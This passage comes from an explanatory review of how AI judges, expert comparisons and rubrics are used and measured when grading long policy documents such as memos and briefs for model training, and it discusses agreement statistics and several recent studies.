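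This supports using a judge to confirm that models beat professors, but it supports the ranking of the models less strongly. A judge that always favoured the model would also match the majority on most pairs of a model and a professor, but it would be useless for choosing between two models. Salinas and colleagues express less confidence in the order of closely ranked systems than in the broad pattern.

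Even the human results carry over only partly to long analysis. They show that experts can agree on which answer is better when no answer is uniquely correct, which a preference-based reward for policy memos would need. But a 90-word answer is too short to contain many of the faults that ruin a memo, such as a revenue estimate on page 2 that contradicts the recommendation on page 9, and a reader cannot find such a fault in 45 seconds. The professors were also working quickly, so their answers do not show what they would write with a week and access to a library. Nobody measured what students learned. Julian Nyarko, who led the research, says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that how best to use such tools to improve learning is an open question.

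### Ranking policy proposals without criteria

Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, used material much closer to a policy memo. They removed the policy recommendations from ten papers in the 2024 issues of a Chinese social security journal, on subjects such as pensions, care for disabled old people and insurance for delivery riders. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 read what remained and wrote their own recommendations. For each paper, three experts then ranked the two models' recommendations and the original ones, without knowing who had written which.

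The researchers gave the experts no list of criteria, fearing that a list would hide strengths and weaknesses nobody had anticipated. The experts ranked the proposals and explained what was good and bad about each. A ranking of three proposals gives three pairwise preferences, which are the usual training data for a reward model.

DeepSeek-R1's proposals came first for nine of the ten papers, and GPT-4o's came last for nine. Both models are now old, so the experts' comments are more useful than the rankings. They praised DeepSeek-R1 for specific measures, numerical targets and coordination between government departments. For example, it proposed calculating low-paid delivery riders' pension contributions on 40 to 50% of the usual base, and fining companies two to three times the contributions they evaded. But the experts found its proposals more expensive, riskier and harder to carry out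 than the human ones.

The experts still ranked DeepSeek-R1 first. A reward model trained only on the rankings could easily come to favour ambitious, costly schemes, because these repeatedly ranked first. A developer would need the experts' comments to know that the numerical targets were worth keeping and the costs needed work.

The study has a flaw that could have affected the ranking. The models wrote in bullet points and the human authors in paragraphs, so the researchers converted the human text into bullet points to disguise its origin. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models being ranked, drafted the conversion, and other experts checked that the meaning had survived. The disguise was sensible, but the conversion may have removed reasoning that made the human proposals persuasive. Ke and colleagues also do not report how often the three experts agreed, so a reader can't tell whether the ranking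 reflects a common standard.

### Comparing a day's work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence on comparing long professional documents. The OpenAI researchers collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law and government work. The 220 tasks they released publicly take a professional nearly seven hours each on average. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared unlabelled work by people and by models, spending over an hour on each comparison on average. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), these judges used detailed rubrics to decide, so they may have had less freedom in their choices than the law professors had.

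The experts' choices reflected both substance and presentation. Among the 2025 models in the test, Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and stood out for its layout and formatting, while GPT-5 stood out for its accuracy. Over half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. When the researchers gave it a long set of instructions, mostly about checking its formatting, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. A client would be right to object to the squares, but a reward model trained on such comparisons could reward tidier formatting as much as better analysis.

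A table of comparisons also counts answers of very different quality as the same loss. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but not as good as the human's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, and in 23% of cases they thought GPT-5 should have won. The reader of a policy memo presumably cares most about the difference between a slightly dull recommendation and a catastrophic one.

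Patwardhan and colleagues also measured how closely graders agreed. They scored a verdict 1 if it favored the model's work, 0 if it favored the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement was 1 minus the difference between two scores, so a win and a tie counted as half agreement. It averaged 70.8% between two professionals and 65.7% between a professional and an automated grader, which the researchers based on GPT-5 and trained to compare work as the professionals did.

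These figures are less impressive than they look. Two graders tossing coins would agree half the time, and a grader that called every comparison a tie would do at least as well. The 5-point gap may also understate how far the automated grader is from the best possible agreement. If 82% of professionals favoured the same piece of work in every pair, two professionals picked at random would agree about 71% of the time, but a grader that always chose the majority's favourite would agree with a random professional 82% of the time.

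Agreement was highest on weaker models, whose work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. The automated grader also agreed less with professionals on strong OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own writing. Graders used in training must be good at the difficult comparisons. GRPO compares several drafts by the same model, which probably differ less from each other than a model's work differs from a professional's, so agreement on those drafts could well be below 71%.

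*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports a newer agreement rate for GDPval tasks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 71.9%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 84%. The study also counted ties as wins for the AI system, so its rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65.7%.

### Choosing between comparisons and rubrics

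Which method makes better use of experts' time depends heavily on the length of the answers. In the 10 to 20 hours that a ProfBench expert needed for one task, a law professor could make 800 to 1,600 comparisons of short answers, while a GDPval grader would make fewer than twenty. Comparisons are therefore a quick way to learn what experts prefer in short answers, especially when the experts can't easily explain their preferences. For a long memo, an hour's reading produces only one preference, with no record of what the expert noticed.

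The economist writes a rubric once and can use it to score every draft the model writes on that question. The rubric can include details that a reward model trained on other questions would lack, such as which suburbs have no train. She can also make sure that an unsupported causal claim loses marks however well the rest of the memo reads. With comparisons, she would have to rely on enough experts noticing such claims and changing their choices because of them.

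Comparisons are more informative when the rubric is missing something important, as the economist's was. None of the three research groups that collected these expert judgements used them to train a model that writes, so their results don't show which method would produce better memos. But for a long policy memo, it probably makes sense to use a rubric for the reward and check it with a small number of comparisons. The economist could compare a few dozen pairs of drafts and see whether her rubric gives the higher score to the drafts she prefers. When it scores the memo with forty different rates higher and she prefers the other one, she can work out why and add a criterion about how hard the scheme would be to run.

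## How an AI judge grades, and how agreement with experts is measured

If the economist's rubric gives the higher score to a memo she dislikes, she may have left out a criterion, or the judge may have misapplied one. To find out which, she has to grade some drafts with the rubric herself and compare her verdicts with the judge's. What she learns depends on how she asked the judge to grade and how she measures agreement.

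### What the judge reads and returns

The judge's prompt normally contains the task, the draft, one or more criteria, and instructions for applying them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt, which requires a short explanation and a verdict of true or false. Its instructions cover cases on which graders might otherwise disagree. A criterion with several requirements is met only if the answer meets them all, but an answer needn't include every example that follows "such as". If a criterion describes a fault, the judge reports whether the fault is present, and the scoring formula turns that verdict into a gain or a loss. A draft with no unsupported causal claims should therefore get "false" on the economist's last criterion.

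Some prompts let the judge decline to grade a criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a grading program that accepts "cannot assess" as a verdict and lets the developer choose whether to drop that criterion from the score or count it as failed. The economist might need this option for her traffic estimate, because the judge can see that a memo cites a source but can't check the figure unless the prompt includes the source.

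A developer can also give the judge a reference answer. If that answer is an expert's policy memo, it could bias the judge towards her recommendation, as a rubric derived from the memo would.

The explanation lets a person check the verdict, although a model may write it to justify the verdict rather than to reach it. The order of the two also seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues trained small models on medical and scientific questions, asking the judge for its verdict before its explanation gave the best result in 12 of 16 comparisons. They suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken explanation and then follow it to the wrong verdict.

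### One mark, many verdicts or several judges

In the simplest design, the judge gives each draft one overall mark. It has to weigh all the draft's strengths and weaknesses at once, and it may give a 3 out of 5 to drafts of quite different quality.

Asking the judge about each criterion in a separate call guards against the halo effect, in which a good impression on one point raises the marks on others. But it takes many more calls. Grading the 320,000 medical answers of Gunjal and colleagues this way, at 7.5 criteria each, would take 2.4 million calls.

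Putting all the criteria in one call brings the number of calls back to 320,000, but Zhang and colleagues found that it made judges less accurate in seven of eight settings. A judge with 3 billion parameters became more lenient, especially on criteria early or midway through the list, while one with 20 billion changed much less. Larger judges may handle very long lists better. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, gave a judge around a hundred criteria at a time and ran the same prompts three times. About 91% of the verdicts were the same in all three runs. That doesn't show the verdicts were accurate, since a judge that always answered "yes" would also give the same verdicts every time.

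A judge can also compare two drafts and pick the better one. This avoids bunched marks, but comparing every pair in a group of 16 drafts takes 120 calls. Many judges also favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, so a careful developer would have the judge compare each pair in both orders, which takes 240 calls.

Finally, several judges can vote, but in practice their mistakes overlap heavily. If the mistakes were independent, three judges who were each right 80% of the time would reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models with Jev, a grading model that returns probabilities instead of text. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if their mistakes had been independent.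 On all seven test sets that used graded scales, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human marks.

Combining several AI judges by vote can give less accurate grades than using the best judge alone. In a test of chatbot answers in *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash alone matched 60.4% of the reference labels, while a vote between it and two weaker models matched 57.1%.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

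The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of verdicts on which two graders match. It overstates how well the judge grades when most verdicts are the same. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested judges against 6,853 verdicts by physicians, who had marked 77% of the criteria as met. A judge that always answered "met" would have agreed with the physicians 77% of the time.

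Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the economist and the judge grade the same 100 criteria, and each marks 80 as met.

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economist: met** | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| **Economist: not met** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

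The judge and the economist agree on 75 + 15 = 90 of the 100 criteria, or 90%. If each had assigned the same number of "met" verdicts at random, both would be expected to choose "met" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the criteria and "not met" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A judge that always answered "met" would agree with the economist on 80% of the criteria, but chance agreement would also be 80%, so its kappa would be 0.

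Kappa depends on how common each verdict is. If the economist and the judge had each marked half the criteria as met, 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. So a higher kappa on one rubric than on another may reflect a different mix of verdicts rather than a better judge.

Kappa also combines two kinds of mistake that can affect training differently. In the table, the judge recognised 75 of the 80 criteria that the drafts met (94%), but only 15 of the 20 that they failed (75%). The five undeserved passes are probably more harmful than the five undeserved fails. *MAM-AI* reports the two rates separately because a lenient judge does well on the first and badly on the second.

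### Correlation and mean error

For marks on a scale, researchers often report correlation, which measures how closely two graders' marks rise and fall together. Suppose the economist gives five memos 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 out of 10, and the judge gives them 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the judge puts the worst and best memos only two points apart and the economist puts them eight apart. Mean absolute error, the average gap between the two graders' marks, does reflect this disagreement. The gaps are 3, 1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3, for an average of 1.8 points.

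Going by the judge's marks, a city that accepted only memos with at least 8 out of 10 would reject all five. GRPO would be unaffected, because it rescales the marks within each group. But if the judge had to give whole numbers, rounding halves up, its marks would become 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7. The best memo would then tie with the second best, so training could no longer favour it.

Real AI judges can also err towards the ends of the scale. Gemini 3 Flash ranked the chatbot answers in *Autorubric* much as the reference labels did, with a correlation of 0.81. But on a scale from 0 to 1, its scores averaged 0.17 higher than the labels and clustered at the extremes. The labels came from a language model, so this is evidence of how the measures can diverge, but not of how well Gemini matches experts.

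### When the experts disagree

All these comparisons are harder to interpret when experts disagree. Physicians disagree on 22.5% of the cases in HealthBench, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), and the professionals in GDPval reached only 70.8% agreement. If two experts give opposite verdicts on 20% of a rubric's criteria, a judge can match only one of them on each of those, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 90%.

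Disagreement among experts can also make a poor judge look good. When two experts give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, even a coin toss will match one of them. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows this effect on a test that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, Claude 3 Sonnet agreed with the majority of people (0.72) about as well as people agreed with one another (0.70). But on the 58% of questions where everyone had given the same answer, Claude gave a different one 11% of the time.

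A developer should therefore report agreement separately for criteria on which experts are unanimous and criteria on which they split. When the judge disagrees with unanimous experts, the mistake is clearly the judge's. When experts split, the economist may need to rewrite the criterion or accept that they disagree. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that adding examples and context to a rubric raised agreement between people and AI graders on essays and instruction-following, while more complex criteria tended to lower it.

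### RAND's comparison of judge designs

The most direct comparison of AI judge designs is *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In the study, AI judges re-marked four sets of work that people had already marked. The set closest to policy analysis contained 235 argumentative essays by American school students. Two or three expert graders had marked each essay from 1 to 6. Biologists with doctorates had marked two other sets, which contained 48 answers to biology questions and 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA. The fourth set contained 596 responses to harmful requests.

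In the simplest design, the judge received the whole rubric and gave one mark. The researchers compared this with rewriting the rubric in more detail, checking listed items separately, breaking the rubric into weighted subcriteria, and using a program to tune the instructions.

Their headline finding is that the single-rubric design cut mean error by 9 to 25 percentage points. This is little evidence that the design helped, because the judges it was compared with also used single rubrics. The 25-point gain was on the harmful requests, where error was 9.8% of the scale for GPT-4.1 and 34.6% for Prometheus, an older model trained specifically for grading. Most of this gain presumably came from using a stronger model.

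Comparing designs within the same model is more informative:

| Work and judge | Who wrote the separate criteria | Mean error, one overall mark | Mean error, criteria split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, GPT-4.1 | a model | 13.4% | 13.6% |
| Essays, GPT-4o | a model | 11.9% | 15.5% |
| Harmful requests, GPT-4.1 | a model | 9.8% | 23.5% |
| Biology, GPT-4.1 | experts | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Biology, Claude 3.5 Haiku | experts | 26.3% | 15.5% |

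For the essays and harmful requests, a language model invented the subcriteria, and a program chose weights to fit 85 examples that other models had written and graded. Dev and colleagues suspect the weights fit those examples too closely to work on real answers. Another likely reason is that the experts had given each essay one overall mark, which a weighted sum of subcriteria might not match.

For the biology questions, the experts had already written lists of up to 22 items. Splitting these lists helped the smaller models and slightly hurt the larger ones, though many of the differences could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria at once. The economist's rubric is more like the biologists' lists than like the invented subcriteria, so she has little reason from the RAND results to replace her separate verdicts with one overall mark.

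The judges were very cheap. In a pilot, three administrative assistants took about five hours to grade 47 essays each. GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs, and the researchers estimate that it took less than a thousandth of the time and money. Its lead over three research assistants on the biology questions was half as large and could have been due to chance. These comparisons don't show that a judge can replace an expert, because the assistants had no special expertise. GPT-4.1's average error on the essays was around two-thirds of a grade, and drafts of a memo by a single model may differ by less than that. The five judges are now old, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering.

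### When a judge agrees with experts more than they agree with each other

Luan and colleagues tested newer judges on financial reports, which resemble policy memos more closely than school essays do. They took 104 questions from users of a financial research service and collected ten AI-written reports on each. Language models then read the reports and wrote 14,450 yes-or-no criteria. Three analysts, each with about ten years' experience, graded a sample of 4,052 report-criterion pairs. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro graded the same sample.

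On average, two analysts agreed on 81.1% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.622. A model and an analyst agreed on 84.8%, with a kappa of 0.694.

This doesn't mean the models understand finance better than the analysts. Suppose the analysts share a standard, and each independently departs from it on 10% of pairs through haste or oversight. Two analysts would then agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A judge that departed from the standard on 7% of pairs would agree with an analyst 84% of the time. The judge would apply the analysts' standard more consistently than they do, but the standard could be wrong.

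The result supports using the judge as Luan and colleagues did, to replace analysts in applying yes-or-no criteria to a thousand reports. It gives less support for using the judge as a reward. Elangovan and colleagues point out that people's mistakes tend to be random, while machines' mistakes tend to be systematic. An analyst's random mistakes would partly cancel out over thousands of drafts, but if the judge's mistakes all favour one kind of draft, training will push the model towards writing that kind.

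The average also combines very different agreement rates for easy and contested criteria. On 71% of the pairs, the three analysts all agreed with one another, and so did the three models. The two groups gave the same verdict on 98.7% of these pairs. On the rest, their majority verdicts matched only about 70% of the time.

Luan and colleagues then discarded every criterion on which the three models disagreed about any of the ten reports, followed by those that gave every report the same verdict. They call the remaining 2,600 criteria "gold", by which they mean reproducible and informative, not proven correct. On a congestion-charge memo, the same filter would probably keep "states the proposed toll" and might well drop "weighs the delay in the Bronx fairly", the criterion that most needs an expert's judgement.

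Rewriting contested criteria may not solve the problem either. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model clarify the parts of rubrics on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose by 0.069, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

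### Whether the most accurate judge trains the best model

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the judge that agrees best with the reference verdicts also produces the best trained model. They used GRPO to train two models, each with under 2 billion parameters. A judge graded eight answers to each medical or scientific question, scoring each criterion either as true/false or from 0 to 10.

Training on marks out of 10 produced a better model than training on true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used the larger judge. Yet that judge's marks were less accurate than its verdicts in all four settings where the researchers measured accuracy, so the more accurate grading method did not always produce the better model.

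The evidence for this is fairly weak. Many of the gains were small, such as a rise from 0.158 to 0.164 on HealthBench. The reference verdicts came from three stronger models rather than experts. The two accuracy figures also measure slightly different things, since a mark of 7 counts as 90% correct when the reference is 8, while a true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to marks out of 10 producing fewer ties. If all eight drafts in a group tie, the model learns nothing from them, however accurate the verdicts are, because no draft scores above the mean. Partial ties also lose information. In an example from the paper, six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The top six each get an advantage of about 0.47, so training reinforces them equally, even if an expert would call one excellent and another adequate.

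For the economist, a mark out of 10 on "identifies who would lose" could separate a memo that mentions low-paid drivers in passing from one that estimates what each group would pay. Both memos might pass if the judge could only mark the criterion true or false.

Ties alone do not explain how well the trained model scores, though. In one medical setting, asking the larger judge for a verdict without an explanation raised the share of groups with identical rewards from 6% to 39%, but the trained model scored about the same. Perhaps the remaining groups provided enough information, or the tied groups would have added little.

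Breaking ties is useful only if the finer marks reflect real differences. Suppose three drafts score 0.80 and a fourth scores 0.81 because of a quirk in the judge. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is tiny here, the fourth draft gets an advantage of 1.73, as large as the faultless Draft D got under a pass mark. The economist can check for this by having the judge grade the same drafts several times. If a draft's score varies more between runs than scores vary between drafts, much of the training signal from that group will be noise.

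## Policy documents: what graders have been shown to measure

Judges that agree with experts on financial reports and school essays may still grade policy memos badly, so the economist would want them tested on policy documents. Researchers have begun to do this, but the tasks are narrower than hers, which is to compare three ways of charging drivers and pick one. In these tests, models summarise one scientific paper for policymakers, answer questions about a policy, draft a recommendation from an inspector's findings, or decide whether a claim matches a report.

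### Briefs written from a single paper

For *Sci2Pol*, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) collected 85 policy briefs that scientists had written about their own papers, mostly for Nature journals on energy, climate, cities and sustainability. A typical brief states a problem in a few sentences, describes the findings in about 150 words and the methods in about 100, and ends with four to six bullet points on policy implications. The researchers had 13 language models write briefs from the same papers and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade the results.

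The research team, which included political scientists, wrote the criteria. Four apply to the whole brief: it should cover the paper's main findings, methods and context; make only claims that can be traced to the paper; be concise and suit a policymaker; and give concrete implications tied to the evidence. Separate rubrics cover each section of the brief.

Older automatic measures compare a text with a reference instead. ROUGE counts the words and phrases they share, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of their words. Wu and colleagues show that both can fail. They took a model's brief about how central banks handle climate risks and deleted it section by section. The full brief had a BERTScore of 0.864 against the scientists' version. The score rose slightly, to 0.869, when the methods and policy implications were gone, and was still 0.826 when only the title was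 left. ROUGE, by contrast, gave a low score to text that kept its meaning. When the researchers reworded the scientists' own policy implications and kept nearly the same meaning, the overlap in single words was only 0.41 out of 1.

This is a good reason to distrust word overlap, even though it comes from one brief, but it doesn't show that the judge does better. To show that, researchers would have to compare both kinds of measure with people's scores for a set of briefs. Wu and colleagues compared only the judge with people.

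### How closely the judge matched people

Two people scored ten outputs from each of three models. One of the models was Gemma-3-27B, a fairly small Google model that the researchers had trained to write briefs. These are the average marks out of 100:

| Part of the brief | Trained Gemma: judge / people | DeepSeek-V3: judge / people | GPT-4o: judge / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy problem | 91.8 / 89.2 | 91.5 / 88.4 | 89.2 / 86.3 |
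| Findings | 78.3 / 75.1 | 78.2 / 75.6 | 72.7 / 71.3 |
| Methods | 67.3 / 65.2 | 90.3 / 84.5 | 72.8 / 68.2 |
| Policy implications | 86.7 / 83.3 | 87.6 / 84.5 | 78.4 / 78.3 |
| Whole brief | 83.7 / 80.0 | 83.5 / 79.1 | 68.9 / 65.9 |

The judge scored about 3 points higher than the human graders, which wouldn't matter in GRPO. It ranked the three models in the same order as the human graders did on every row except findings, where two models were nearly tied.

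These figures are averages, and the judge's cover all 85 papers while the people's cover ten. They can't show whether the judge and the people agreed about any particular brief. GRPO needs a judge that can compare drafts from the same model. A judge could correctly rate DeepSeek-V3 above GPT-4o at explaining methods and still be unable to identify the best of DeepSeek-V3's own drafts.

In another test, on individual texts, the researchers took the five summaries that the judge had marked highest and the five it had marked lowest, and asked a policy expert to sort them into good and bad. The expert's sorting matched the judge's on all ten. Someone who knew there were five of each would achieve this by guessing about once in 252 tries, so the judge was clearly detecting something that the expert also saw. But these ten summaries were the easiest to sort. The expert never saw the summaries in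 the middle, which are more like the drafts that training has to rank.

The judge doesn't seem to have a blanket preference for machine writing. It gave briefs by two human evaluators average scores of 93 and 95, while Grok-3-beta, the best of the 13 models, averaged 90 over the full set. This evidence is thin because each person wrote briefs on only three papers.

### Training a model on real briefs

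To train Gemma, Wu and colleagues needed many more briefs than scientists have published. They started with 5.6 million policy documents and kept those that cited no more than three scientific papers, reasoning that such a document is probably about the papers it cites. This left 140,000 paper-document pairs. OpenAI's o3 helped narrow these to 639 pairs in which the document centred on the science, then rewrote the documents in the style of three of the scientists' briefs.

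The training was supervised, which means that Gemma learned to reproduce the 639 rewritten briefs. Nobody used the judge's marks as a reward.

The trained Gemma tied with DeepSeek-V3, a model about 25 times its size. Gemma's average over the whole benchmark rose from 71.4 to 73.4, and DeepSeek-V3's was 73.35. The headline claim is that Gemma overtook DeepSeek-V3, but the gap is less than a tenth of a point and each average has a standard error of more than a point.

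The benchmark also includes 18 tasks, many of which involve no writing, such as putting three shuffled sentences back in order. Gemma's average on the five tasks that involve writing a brief or a section of one fell from 84.8 to 81.5. Its score for whole briefs rose from 80.9 to 83.7, but its score for methods sections fell from 88.1 to 67.3. The two human scorers also gave the methods sections low marks, which suggests that the drop wasn't a quirk of the judge. Wu and colleagues write that the trained model "consistently outperforms" the other two in the human scoring, but their figures show that the scorers preferred DeepSeek-V3 on findings, methods and implications.

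So imitation helped in some places and did damage in others, though less damage here than to the research plans of Goel and colleagues. A rubric-based reward might have caught the decline in methods sections during training, since the judge could detect it. It might also have taught Gemma to write whatever this judge overrates, and a supervised experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

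### Marking answers against a list of key points

*PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how AI judges and people graded individual written answers. Its benchmark, PolicyBench, has about 21,000 questions on American and Chinese government policies. Most are multiple-choice or true-or-false, so a program can mark them, but some of the hardest ask for a written answer, which needs a judge.

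Five senior doctoral candidates in public policy, law and computational social science led the writing of the harder questions. Two judges, drawn at random from a pool of four models, compare each written answer with a reference answer made up of key points and give it a mark from 0 to 5 according to how many points it matches. The final mark is the average of the two. The judges may also give some credit for a correct point that isn't in the reference answer.

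Doctoral candidates in public policy then marked a sample of answers using the same rubric. Their marks correlated with the judges' at 0.87. The average gap was 0.42 points, and 94% of the judges' marks fell within one point of the human ones.

The 94% is the least impressive of these figures, because one point either way covers a large part of a five-point scale. In a separate check, Bao and colleagues had the judges mark ten answers three times each. A grader that gave every answer a 4 without reading it would have been within one point of the judges' average on eight of the ten. The correlation is harder to get by accident, since a grader that always gives the same mark would show none. But the paper doesn't report how many answers were in the sample, and a high correlation is easier to achieve when some answers are excellent and others plainly wrong.

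The doctoral candidates had the same list of key points as the judges. Bao and colleagues credit this design for the strong agreement, and they are probably right, because it turns most of the grading into a search for listed points, which models do well. The result is therefore only weak evidence of whether the candidates would have chosen those points themselves, or would have judged an answer good without the list.

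A reference answer can also be wrong, or at least doubtful. One sample question asks how much the local government pays if the cost of a $2 million disaster project rises by 1.91% and the federal government pays 80%. The reference answer is $7,640, which is the local share of the increase, but the question arguably asks for the local share of the whole project, which would be $407,640. Under the judge's instructions, a calculation with the wrong final figure scores zero, however good the explanation. On a written version of this question, a model that answered $407,640 would therefore score zero, and a doctoral candidate following the same rubric would presumably agree with the judge.

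When the judges marked the same answers repeatedly, their scores were fairly stable, but an answer could gain or lose half a point between runs. That much variation is fine for ranking models over thousands of questions, but it could reorder eight similar drafts of one memo.

### When a model answers its own questions

Bao and colleagues also tested whether three models do better on questions they wrote themselves. GPT-4o scored 75% on a set written by all three and 82% on a set it had written alone. Alibaba's Qwen-3 rose from 89% to 92%, while Claude-4-Sonnet fell from 84% to 69%. The researchers attribute the rises to familiarity and Claude's fall to being too strict with its own work.

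The scores of the other models suggest a duller explanation, which is that some of the question sets were harder than others. Llama-4 wrote none of the questions, and it gained 6 points on GPT-4o's set, nearly as much as GPT-4o did. All seven models in the test scored higher on Qwen-3's questions, and Qwen-3 itself gained the least. Six of the seven scored lower on Claude's. (The table of results also needs some care, because it gives Claude-4-Haiku an average of 91.2%, higher than any of the scores being averaged.)

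The experiment does show that the choice of question writer can change how models rank. The ranking on GPT-4o's questions had a correlation of only 0.34 with the ranking on the shared set. A developer who has one model write every rubric runs a similar risk, since the rubrics will reflect the aspects of policy that model tends to emphasize. Pooling criteria from several models, as Li and colleagues did, looks like a sensible precaution for policy work as well.

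Bao and colleagues also trained their own model, again by supervised learning. They split a 7-billion-parameter model's extra training among three specialised modules, for recalling facts, interpreting policies and applying them. On American policies, its accuracy rose from 23% to 35% at recall and from 47% to 57% at application, but only from 42.3% to 42.8% on questions about a policy's aims, the interests it affects and the institutions involved. Those questions are the closest to the economist's criterion about who would lose from the charge.

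### Recommendations after something has gone wrong

For *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) gathered 110 reports by inspectors and review boards on British care homes, American foster care and adoption services, and serious incidents involving children in Britain. Two people read each report and picked out the recommendations clearly linked to a particular piece of evidence. GPT-4o and two other models then wrote their own recommendations from the evidence.

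Five experts with experience of government policymaking rated 240 of these from 1 to 3. They saw the evidence and the original recommendation, and their criteria included fluency, logical sense, relevance to the evidence, and how well the new recommendation matched the original. The AI judges used the same scale but did not see the evidence, and rated only how far the facts in the two recommendations agreed.

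Edwards and colleagues report discrepancies between the evaluation methods and conclude that the task needs its own. This may be partly because matching the original is a poor test of a recommendation. In one of their examples, the reviewers of a child-protection case found that social workers should have explored the family's relationships further, and that a genogram (a diagram of the family and how its members get on) would have helped. But the official recommendation was for a local body to produce a seven-minute briefing on gut feelings and professional curiosity.

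A model that recommended drawing a genogram in every such case would have followed the evidence more closely than the officials did, but a judge comparing its recommendation with the officials' would give it a low mark. The researchers say that people often write these recommendations badly, so it is odd to use them as the standard. The experts could at least notice the problem, because they had the evidence in front of them.

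This matters for any developer who plans to use past memos as reference answers. Governments have large archives of them, and a judge can easily measure how closely a new memo resembles an old one. A model trained this way would learn to imitate the old memos, including the bad ones.

### Checking a memo against its sources

If resemblance is a poor guide, the judge could instead check the memo's claims against its sources, which the economist needs for her criterion on unsupported causal claims. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) at RAND tested whether models can do this. With some help from AI, they wrote claims about the contents of published policy reports. The models had to sort each claim into one of six categories of truthfulness, which distinguish problems such as unsupported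 assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions.

The models were right between 48% and 54% of the time. That is much better than guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time if the six categories were equally common, but it is not good enough for grading. If a judge were right about each claim 51% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would classify all ten claims in a memo correctly about once in 850 memos.

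A reward doesn't usually need six categories, though. The economist wants to know whether a claim has support, and a judge that confuses a partial inaccuracy with an unsupported assertion would still deduct the points. Its accuracy on that simpler question could be well above 54%. But her criterion depends on the kind of distinction the six categories were meant to capture. "Traffic fell by a tenth after the toll began" and "the toll cut traffic by a tenth" can cite the same page of a report, and that page may justify only the first.

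In other tests, accuracy depends heavily on how subtle the false claims are. Wu and colleagues asked their 13 models whether a paper supported or contradicted a stated policy implication, and 12 of them were right more than 90% of the time. The supported implications came from the scientists' briefs, and o3 wrote the false ones to contradict the paper. On scientific and medical claims from older datasets, the same 13 models scored 54 to 61%, while two people who tried 25 of the claims scored 84% and 92%.

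Outright contradictions are presumably easier to spot than half-truths, which are more common in memos. Abdurahaman and colleagues found that AI systems struggled to write complex claims well, so people had to correct or rewrite much of the output. A developer who tests a judge on machine-written falsehoods could therefore greatly overestimate its accuracy.

The type of mistake also matters, because undeserved passes probably do more harm in training than undeserved fails. In the test with the contradictory implications, the small Gemma-3-12B accepted 10.6% of the false implications and rejected 0.9% of the true ones, while GPT-4o accepted 0.3% of the false ones and rejected 4.8% of the true ones. GPT-4o would therefore be the safer judge of the two.

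### What the criteria leave out

Together, these graders assess coverage, clarity and faithfulness to a source. A memo on a congestion charge needs all three, but it can have them and still be bad advice.

Faithfulness to one source can make a memo less useful. Wu and colleagues give an example of a model inventing content in a brief based on a paper about companies that may one day be paid to remove carbon dioxide from the air. According to the paper, these companies' profits could increase inequality. Qwen3-8B's brief added proposals for public or cooperative ownership and progressive taxes, which aren't in the paper. This is a fault in a summary, but a minister who had asked for advice on the same problem would expect options that go beyond one paper, and might find too few in the faithful version.

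Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can combine several sources. Their judge could give full marks to a separate brief on each of the three conflicting studies of New York's air.

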